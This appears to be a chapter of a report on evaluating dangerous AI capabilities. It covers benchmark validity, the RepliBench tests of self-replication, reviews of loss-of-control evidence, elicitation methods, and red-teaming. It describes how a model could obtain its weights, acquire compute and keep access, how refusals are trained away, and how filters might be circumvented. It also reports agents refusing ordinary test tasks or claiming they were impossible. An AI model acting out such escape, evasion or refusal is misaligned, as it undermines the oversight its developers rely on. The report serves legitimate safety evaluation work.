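Bean and colleagues examine in detail the benchmark GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren that its designers presented as a way to study informal reasoning. A model also has to read each problem correctly and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer might not be a failure of reasoning. Models also do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of schoolchildren's math, but they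 want more support for treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

They make eight recommendations, several of which apply directly to dangerous capabilities: defining the ability precisely, measuring its components separately, checking whether the answer format is causing failures, and studying models' errors. They single out the 2024 dangerous-capability tests by Phuong and colleagues as a good example of clear definitions. Phuong's team also ran tasks repeatedly and found that the best scores came from responses the models rarely produced, which a single attempt would probably have missed.

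The review covers benchmarks from academic conferences up to 2024 and leaves out those that companies released without peer review. It therefore doesn't show how common these faults are in developers' private tests, where outsiders have even less opportunity to find them.

### A worked example: RepliBench

AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests the abilities a model would need for autonomous replication, which means making copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. In this case the actor is the model, and the harm is that copies spread beyond its developer's control. There was no long record of failed attempts to show which obstacle mattered most, so it made sense to test abilities at every stage. AISI groups them into four:

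1. Obtain the model's weights.
2. Obtain computing power.
3. Copy the model onto the new machines.
4. Keep access to those machines.

The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The full benchmark has 20 evaluations. In December 2025 AISI reported results for 11 of them, covering all four stages. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The top five models did best at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access.

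AISI warns that success on these tasks doesn't guarantee success in the real world, and that the abilities they test are improving "only in controlled, simplified environments". In the real world, a model would also have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, but that concerns propensity and doesn't affect the capability scores. The scores are more than a year old, so current models may well do better.

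### From component scores to the whole task

Suppose that a model has to complete four steps, has an 80% chance of completing each, and succeeds or fails at each one independently. Its chance of completing all four is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A model that looks reliable at every step would fail at the whole task more often than not. The average across steps can be even more misleading when the steps differ in difficulty. For example, a hypothetical model with success rates of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% on four steps would average 60%, close to the figure AISI reported, but would have only about a 6% chance of completing all four. If it succeeded 60% of the time on each step, its average would be the same, but its chance of completing all four would be 13%. The top models' results on RepliBench are also uneven, with weaker performance at the later stages, so their average is a poor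 guide to whether they could complete the whole task.

Leaving out a necessary step makes the estimated chance of success too high. If the designer forgot a fifth step, such as avoiding detection, and the model has a 10% chance of managing it, the overall chance falls from 41% to about 4%. Including an unnecessary step, such as requiring an open-weight model to steal its own weights, makes the estimate too low.

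Correlation between steps can raise or lower the overall success rate. Suppose each of the four steps still has an 80% success rate. If the same underlying skill decides all four, the model either completes everything or fails everything, and the overall rate is 80%. If no attempt fails more than one step, each step rules out a different 20% of attempts, and only 20% succeed throughout. Component scores of 80% are therefore compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 20% to 80%.

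To work out the true figure, a tester needs the chance of completing each step given what happened in the steps before it:

*P*(all four) = *P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 1 and 2) × *P*(4 | 1, 2 and 3)

Here *P*(2 | 1) means the chance of completing step 2 after completing step 1. Separate tests don't measure this if the tester prepares a clean starting point for each one, because a model working alone has to deal with any problems it created in earlier steps. It may also be able to try again. If the model could notice each failure and retry once, with the same independent 80% chance, it would complete each step 96% of the time and the whole sequence about 85% of the time. Whether retries are realistic depends on the threat, since a failed attempt might alert someone.

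In AISI's biology tests, models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete a design, sometimes because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. A test designer who wants to make claims about a whole task should therefore test at least some complete sequences of steps, even if separate components are cheaper and safer to test.

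### How strong is the evidence on loss of control?

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed the validity of 19 studies, including RepliBench, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They looked at eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including autonomous replication, strategic deception and self-preservation. Some studies addressed more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs in all.

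Three of the researchers rated every pair on construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the findings carry over to real-world conditions). They chose between "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. Counting up their final ratings gives this result:

| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
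| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

The researchers then turned the ratings into judgements about the evidence. If a study had even one "insufficient" rating, they called its evidence "speculative". If it had mostly "caution" ratings, they judged the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings could support a judgement of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". They judged six of the eight properties weakly plausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and aren't estimates of probability.

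RepliBench received "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two. Uuk and colleagues counted its 2025 results as evidence against autonomous replication, because the models fell short of what replication would require. A study by Pan and colleagues, which tested fewer but more integrated scenarios, provided evidence for it, so the overall judgement on replication was "speculative". The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, before AISI published the later scores.

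RepliBench narrowly avoided a rating of insufficient for content validity. The scoring guide gives testing replication "via isolated subtasks with no end-to-end integration" as an example of insufficient content validity. One of the three raters marked RepliBench insufficient, and if a second had done so, its evidence would have been classed as speculative too.

All three raters agreed on only 60% of the scores, although a majority agreed on all but one. They chose "caution" for nearly 79% of their individual ratings, so the scale does little to separate better studies from worse ones. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their rules for combining the ratings, because there is no independent measure of how plausible loss of control is. When they considered how stricter or more generous raters might have scored the studies, situational awareness moved from "highly implausible"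 to "weakly plausible".

Negative results need careful interpretation because even a well-designed test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. One study of situational awareness received the review's only "highly implausible" judgement because the models failed such a test, but those models were from 2025 or earlier. The finding on external validity is more robust, since no study received a "reasonable" rating for it. Uuk and colleagues think this limitation may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and spread would itself be dangerous.

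### Do biology tests measure knowledge or the ability to do harm?

In June 2025, Epoch AI asked whether developers' biology evaluations measure the risk that a model will help amateurs develop biological weapons. Amateurs lack more than knowledge. Epoch AI considers WMDP and parts of LAB-Bench substantially less informative than the Virology Capabilities Test, which targets relevant tacit knowledge.

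*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a similar dispute. Some people worried that models scoring among the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants could soon teach terrorists to make a dangerous virus. Others replied that these tests measured recall of facts anyone could find with a search engine. In terms of the design chain, they doubted that a lack of facts stops the actor. The essay argues for harder tests, so that a pass would be more convincing.

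Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and cited the model's continued improvement in relevant knowledge and capabilities. High test scores can be worrying enough to justify safeguards even if they don't prove that a model is dangerous. This reasoning is less useful to a developer who wants to show that a model is safe without those safeguards, or to a government deciding how much risk remains, because both need to know how scores relate to harm.

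*FUSE* goes some way beyond knowledge by measuring three things separately in the same set of models:

- how much hazardous-domain knowledge a model shows on multiple-choice questions
- how well the deployed system resists a series of increasingly insistent requests
- how often it answers open-ended hazardous questions, and how actionable the answers are

The second measure, resistance, tests a model's safeguards rather than its capability, although *FUSE* includes it in its broader definition of dangerous capability. Among 12 commercial models tested on chemistry and biology, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge estimates, but Claude scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance and DeepSeek scored 60.2.

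Much of that gap may come from a filter outside the model. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 67.8% of conversation turns, and *FUSE* counts an empty reply as a successful refusal. In the 76 scenarios where every turn produced a reply, Claude averaged 69.4, about nine points above DeepSeek's overall score. Those scenarios may not be typical, but anyone who got around the filter might find the model much less resistant than its overall score suggests.

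*FUSE* also argues that its three measures capture distinct things because the correlations between them are only weak to moderate. This evidence is thin because it comes from only 12 models. The correlation between knowledge and how actionable the answers are is 0.47, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. *FUSE* states that its results don't establish external construct validity. Experts graded the written answers, but nobody tested whether a higher score means a person could get further with a real attack.

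## How is a model brought to show its full ability?

Even on the right task, a model can get a misleadingly low score if the tester runs it badly. The instructions may be unclear, the model may lack a tool it needs, or the run may stop shortly before the model would have succeeded. An attacker may later remove obstacles that the tester left in place.

### Six methods and the attackers they imitate

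Testers have six main ways to get more out of a model, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Attacker it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions and worked examples | The text the model reads | The tester's time and a longer prompt | Anyone with a chat window |
| Repeated attempts | The number of chances to succeed | Every attempt costs about as much as the first | A patient user who can tell when an attempt has worked |
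| Tools and scaffolds | What the model can do and how it keeps track of its work | Programming time | A programmer, or someone who downloads an agent that others have built |
| Larger token budgets | How long the agent can work | Computing charges, up to about $100 a run in recent cyber tests | A group with money to spend |
| A version without refusal training | The model's willingness to do the task | Extra training, or an agreement with the developer | Someone who has found a way past the safeguards |
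| Further training on the task | The model's weights | Data, specialist staff and sometimes millions of dollars of computing | An expert team that has the weights |

The order is only approximate, because a little further training can cost less than thousands of long agent runs. Further training might also help with a model that underperforms on purpose.

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable model dangerous. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

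1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An attacker benefits from this only if failures have minor consequences and successes are easy to recognise. Someone breaking into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, but a novice with 20 different laboratory protocols may have to try them one by one and pay for materials each time. When testing for a threat like the second, the tester should make the model commit to one answer.

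Unless a model's weights are public, outside testers usually depend on the developer for a version without refusal training. The checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers switch off external filters and give outside evaluators at least a "helpful-only" version, which tries to carry out any request.

### How much do these methods add?

Ten extra points on a math test and ten extra points on a trivia quiz are not the same size of improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted the effects of different methods into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that someone trains a model with an amount of computing *C*, and that a method such as a better prompt then raises its score. Let *C′* be the amount of computing needed to train a model that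 reaches the higher score without the method. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

A gain of 5 means that the method improves the score as much as five times the training computing would have.

Davidson and colleagues mostly worked out minimum gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. Toolformer, for example, was a small model with extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, on tests of factual knowledge and math. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

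| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
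| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on several benchmarks | About 0.1% | No change |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |

Most of the methods in the review had a gain above 5, and further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people without the money to train a frontier model could therefore afford to improve one.

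Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one of these estimates, and each applies only to particular benchmarks. The estimates are also out of date, because developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models. A tester shouldn't expect another ninefold gain from asking a 2026 reasoning model to think step by step.

### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

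A tester who keeps adjusting a prompt until the model passes a task may end up giving away the answer. To prevent this, testers tune the prompt and scaffold on a set of development tasks, then freeze the set-up and run it on a separate set of test tasks.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, built its "Guidelines for capability elicitation" around this division. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

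1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available scaffold.
2. Run it on the development tasks and fix the most important causes of failure.
3. Repeat until no major cause remains, or until the top five have gone and new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the finished set-up on the test tasks.
5. Read every failed run, work out why it failed, and correct only certain kinds of failure.

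The last step depends on how the tester classifies each failure. A spurious failure has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Examples include refusals, software crashes, and answers submitted unchecked with most of the budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR adds a third category, trade-offs, where a fix for one task may cause problems on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but an agent that checks less may make more mistakes on a hard one.

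Testers may correct spurious failures even on the test tasks. They must not correct real failures there, even if they tried hard to fix similar ones during development. If a failure is classed as a trade-off, they can either fix it wherever it appears or look for a general fix on the development tasks and accept the failures that remain.

METR lets testers correct a spurious failure by running the task again, by repairing the problem and continuing, or by counting the run as a success. Counting it as a success is the riskiest option. A model that refused a task might have failed it anyway, so the score may overstate the model's ability and can no longer be treated as a lower bound. Running the task again avoids this problem.

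METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the tester has tuned the set-up too closely to the development tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. If the score falls after the tester excludes or repeats some runs, someone may be manipulating the result.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the process within a month, though finding and correcting failures by hand takes a lot of work.

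AISI later standardised its practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025). Its researchers choose a baseline for comparison, run a pilot study, and check that answers haven't leaked into the tuning. They also report methods that didn't work, so colleagues don't waste time on them. AISI still regards elicitation as partly a craft and treats some of its advice on the more creative parts as provisional.

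### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

Telling spurious failures from real ones requires looking at the transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which two unnamed developers had released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model had attempted each of 71 practice hacking tasks ten times. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

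One model, B4, did almost no work in about 30% of its attempts. It repeatedly submitted refusals as answers, and called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused. Another model, B5, refused at some point in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning that the task might break the developer's usage policy.

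Refusals can lower a score a good deal. Suppose that a model passes 35% of all its attempts but refuses 30% of them. Its success rate on the attempts it actually makes is then:

0.35 / 0.70 = 50%

This correction is fair only if the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest. Testing a version of the model without refusal training would show whether they are.

Other models gave up. A1 began one message with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration" and then said the task was impossible. On ten tasks that no model solved, three models used between 20% and 60% of their messages to claim that the task had no solution, ask for more information, or give instructions to a user who wasn't there.

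Three models also made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold required one in every message. AISI's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (October 2025), puts two agents below 50%. The calls that models did make contained very few errors, so the main problem was missing calls. AISI also set every reasoning model to "high" reasoning, but the two from one developer hardly reasoned, so a published setting doesn't prove that the model used it.

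AISI didn't repeat the failed attempts with better prompts, so it's unclear how many more tasks the models would have solved. A model that gives up may have had no promising approaches left. The newest models rarely gave up, but one of them, B5, still refused tasks, so refusals can persist after other faults have gone.

### Capability as a curve

Running out of tokens can also make a capable model fail. This used to matter less, because models often got stuck long before they reached the limit. AISI and the security company Irregular tested newer models with 10 to 50 times the usual token limits and published the results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

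Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. If *b* is the budget, *a* is a constant and *k* is the gain from each doubling, then over the range tested:

*S*(*b*) ≈ *a* + *k* log₂ *b*

As an illustration, AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points on average. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

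Long runs are still affordable. They cost AISI about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 per model.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues looked for the same effect in other fields (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They covered seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, though no benchmark included all 12. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they gave six models much larger budgets and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. When a run got long, the scaffold replaced earlier text with a summary so the model could keep working.

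| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
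| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the study used only 12 of its problems. HealthBench is a clear exception to the general pattern, since models gained almost nothing from about 600 times the usual budget. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small because testers already use large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens rather than the usual budget, and reports an improvement of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rises to 10 million.

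Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks more reliably. In cybersecurity, AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% success rate on tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million.

One score can't describe results like these, so AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve:

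*S*(*t*) = (number of runs that have succeeded by token *t*) / (total number of runs)

In an invented example, two models each attempt the same ten tasks once. Model A solves five, after 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 3 million tokens, and never solves the others. Model B solves eight, after 0.5, 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 15, 28 and 45 million tokens.

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 20% |
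| 5 million | 50% | 40% |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% |
| 50 million | 50% | 80% |

A tester with a budget of 1 million tokens would call A twice as capable as B and might send only A for closer study. With 50 million tokens, B is well ahead. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 60%, B would cross that threshold at 15 million tokens, and A would never cross it.

Even a curve depends on how the tester uses the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues raised the success rate from 42% to 61% by dividing a fixed token budget among ten short runs instead of using it all on one long run. On FrontierMath, the same change raised the rate only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with short runs.

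Allowing extra answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised the score by 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. An attacker without an answer key is closer to the second case. Even the 9.3-point gain may be an overestimate, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

In a July 2026 note, METR points out that an agent that knows it has a small budget may plan differently from one that expects to work for days. The early part of a long run may therefore understate what the agent could do with a small budget, so a careful tester would do both long runs and separate small-budget runs.

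### What published papers leave out

Readers can judge such results only if they know how the tester ran the model. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that academic papers tend to test models well behind the frontier, also found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers state the date of the evaluation. Among papers on reasoning models, 2.2% of abstracts disclose whether reasoning was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

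The audit separates three problems that a single score can hide. The tested model may be old, it may be a cheaper version of a stronger model that was already available, or the paper may omit settings such as tools and reasoning. The gap between the tested models and the frontier is growing by about four index points a year.

Small weaknesses in a set-up can add up. If nine independent choices each preserve 90% of a model's performance, together they preserve:

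0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real choices aren't independent, since extra computing can partly make up for a poor scaffold. They also didn't repeat any of the studies, so the audit can't show how many conclusions would change with a stronger model and better elicitation. Still, someone who cites such a paper as evidence that AI can't help with a dangerous task may be relying on results from a weak model with few tools. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist so that readers can at least see what the researchers tested.

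### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can use all six methods, including further training. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied how dangerous such an attacker could make it and whether the result would exceed what people could already do with other models.

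The researchers assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good training software, relevant data and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that role using OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do as well as possible in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges.

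For the cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on easier challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

Removing refusals alone could change a score substantially. The ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, while the retrained version exceeded the expert baseline. The retrained version remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even with extra training aimed at that skill. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help on the two biology tests where the researchers tried it.

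Overall, the retrained versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and lower on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models, and OpenAI used the findings in its decision to release gpt-oss.

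The comparison with other open-weight models is cautious in one respect, because the researchers didn't retrain those models and so probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. But "worst case" is too strong a description, since a government could spend more, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can apply better methods in later years. The study is better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss in 2025 than of the most anyone will ever get from it.

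### When can testers stop?

Testers can't try every method, so they need a way to decide when to stop. One approach is to match their effort to what a particular attacker could do. AISI considers how well the attacker can apply elicitation methods, how much they know about the field, and how much computing they can afford. A test of what a lone novice could do might use good prompts, a published agent and a small budget. If the attacker is a government with access to the weights, the test should include further training.

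Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Here is another invented example:

| Budget per run | Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2 | 5% | $40 |
| Medium | $5 | 25% | $20 |
| Large | $12 | 30% | $40 |

Few runs succeed on a small budget, and much of a large budget goes to runs that were already hopeless. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the medium one here. That is sensible for estimating what a thrifty attacker would do, but an attacker who needs only one success might be willing to pay twice as much. A tester who stops at the medium budget could therefore miss a severe harm.

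Testers can also look for a plateau, where more computing no longer helps. McFadyen and colleagues measure how quickly the score is still rising at the largest budget, *b*:

*g* = (*S*(*b*) − *S*(*b*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They count the curve as flat if *g* is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget. With 500 runs, one late success gives a *g* of about 0.7, so the curve still counts as flat. FrontierMath has 60 runs per model and feedback condition, so one late success gives a *g* of about 5.5, and a curve counts as flat only if it has no late successes. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's practice hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

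A curve can also flatten because of the scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs ended before the model had used its 30 million tokens, because it kept repeating the same answer. A scaffold that made it try something else might have produced more successes. METR therefore wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score much, and ideally to have another team try to improve it. METR accepts that a team trying 100 different strategies might still find one that works.

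The last safeguard is a margin for later improvement. Davidson and colleagues suggest acting before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, because better methods may appear after the test. Tokens may also become cheaper, which would give attackers longer runs for the same money. Suppose that a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 16-hour cyber tasks, but tests it with only 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's tests, a larger budget alone increased the length of task about sevenfold, so the developer should act at about 2.3 hours:

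16 / 7 ≈ 2.3

A developer who had already tested with 50 million tokens could use a smaller margin. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover years of improvement, because the developer can't take the weights back. METR also recommends comparing evaluators' projections with what later agents achieve, to find out whether the margins were large enough.

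## What does red-teaming find that a fixed test does not?

Better elicitation can raise a model's score on a given task, but it can't reveal a danger that none of the tasks cover. Red-teaming is an open-ended search in which people or other models try to get a harmful result out of a model. Red-teamers read each answer before deciding what to try next, so they don't need to know in advance where the problem lies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s was using it in exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security specialists took up the practice before AI developers did.

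Red-teaming sometimes finds behaviors that nobody had thought to test for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that red-teamers trying out GPT-4o's speech features found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice.

Red-teamers can also see how a model behaves over a long piece of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts. But experts who worked through weapons scenarios with the model found faults that this score doesn't reflect. The model understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and some of its yield and dose figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them into later work. Anthropic thinks the faults may be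 more pronounced in the version the experts used, which had no harmlessness safeguards.

### Testing ability and testing safeguards

A red team can test what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. Anthropic's 2026 release shows the difference because Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable, the public version, has extra protections in biology and cybersecurity.

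| | Testing ability | Testing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Version that Anthropic's red-teamers used | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot | Fable 5.1, with its protections on |
| Question | How much could the model help an attacker? | Can an attacker get that help despite the protections? |
| A success | An expert confirms that the help is accurate and valuable | The tester gets a result that the protections should have blocked |
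| Possible reasons for no success | The model lacks the skill, or the testers used it badly | The protections work, or the model couldn't have done the task anyway |

A tester can separate the two explanations in the last cell by giving the same task to an unprotected version of the model. If that version fails too, the result doesn't show whether the protections work.

Tests of unprotected versions can also underestimate a model's ability. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a model at an early stage of training is harder to use and less helpful, so it may not show its full ability. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on hazardous biology tasks.

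Safeguard testing also has to include the software around the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own red-teaming, says the aim is to go beyond benchmarks of the model by imitating real attacks on the complete system.

### An expert exercise from start to finish

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early example from biosecurity. The company and its experts first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone could combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. One alarming answer was not enough, because a real attacker would often need many accurate pieces of information.

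The organisers then choose the red team. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised fields such as natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. The choice affects what the team finds, since a team with no chemist is unlikely to notice a chemical hazard.

Red-teamers work from a brief that sets what they look for and how much freedom they have. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, describes two approaches. In scenario-based probing, experts test whether the model can help with steps that the organisers have defined in advance. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can get. A loose brief leaves more room for unexpected findings, but Feffer and colleagues point out that it can produce findings with little relevance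 to real use.

Next, the organisers decide what access to give the red-teamers. A programming interface lets them send many requests automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a user would see. In 2023, Anthropic's experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to the public. In 2026, red-teamers generally also had web search and research tools.

The sessions take time, partly because biology experts have to learn how to get good work out of a model. Anthropic's 2023 project took more than 150 hours over six months. OpenAI asks its red-teamers to record their findings, usually in a set format that may include the prompts and answers, the type of risk, its severity and their reasons for that rating.

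In 2026, Anthropic's experts scored each scenario for uplift and feasibility. The uplift score runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The feasibility score runs from 0, for a plan with critical errors, to 3, for one that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, but a third gave it 0. The median of the chemistry scores is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average changes the result. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that experts also disagreed about an earlier model. Such disagreement may come from differences in standards, scenarios or skill in using the model,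 and three people are too few to tell which.

The final step is the report, and in 2023 Anthropic published its findings only in general terms. Its models sometimes gave expert-level information, rarely in most of the areas studied but more often in others, and larger models were more capable. The company warned that serious risks might arrive within two or three years if nobody acted to reduce them. It now treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls this a conservative assumption, so it doesn't prove the forecast right.

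### How a finding becomes a repeatable test

Expert sessions are slow and expensive to repeat for every model, so developers try to turn what they find into automated tests. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3 after red-teamers found gaps in its handling of misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. The process went roughly as follows:

1. Red-teamers recorded the prompts that exposed the problems.
2. OpenAI decided what the system should have done with them.
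3. GPT-4 wrote many more prompts based on the originals.
4. A GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or suitably rewrote each request that broke the rules.

The second step is a policy decision as well as a technical one. If no existing rule covers a finding, the company has to write a new rule or decide that the behaviour is acceptable.

Red-teamers' findings about a model's abilities can also lead to new tests. Red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, so OpenAI built evaluations to test whether one model could hide a message this way and another could recover it.

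Once the test exists, a developer can run it on every new model to see whether an old problem has returned. But like any other fixed test, it can be contaminated, and it won't reveal dangers other than the one it was built to detect. In biology, the expert knowledge needed to write and mark the test may also be hazardous, which is why Anthropic called for trusted partners and strong information security.

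The AI Security Institute described a pilot system that uses fixed, automated tests to decide where experts should look. The tests take a few days to run, and worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of closer work with some expert red-teaming. The most serious cases get full expert red-teaming over several weeks. However, if the automated tests miss a danger, the experts may never look for it. The institute said it is an open question how reliable the quicker stages are.

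### What automated attackers add

Automated red-teaming uses a model or other software to write the attacks, and often another model to judge the answers. It can cover far more variations than a person could type, and the tester can repeat it under the same conditions.

Anthropic uses this method to test safeguards against cyber misuse. An attacking model gets up to 400 calls to the protected model and changes its approach when the safeguards block it. Each task runs in an isolated environment and has a concrete goal that software can check. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic had changed some tasks since its previous report, so it reran the older models to make the comparison fair.

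Software can check whether a program has copied a file much more easily than it can check whether a biological design would work. Anthropic plans to stop using one automated DNA-design test partly because its scoring may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would have no biological function. Feffer and colleagues found a similar limit in tests where language models attack other models. The classifiers that score the answers are trained on existing datasets, so they detect only certain kinds of harm.

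People therefore still have to read many of the results. Suppose an automated attacker collects 10,000 answers, of which 10 are harmful. If a classifier catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 109 answers, of which only 8% are harmful. Someone with the right expertise must still review those 109, though that is far fewer than 10,000.

### What a success or a failure proves

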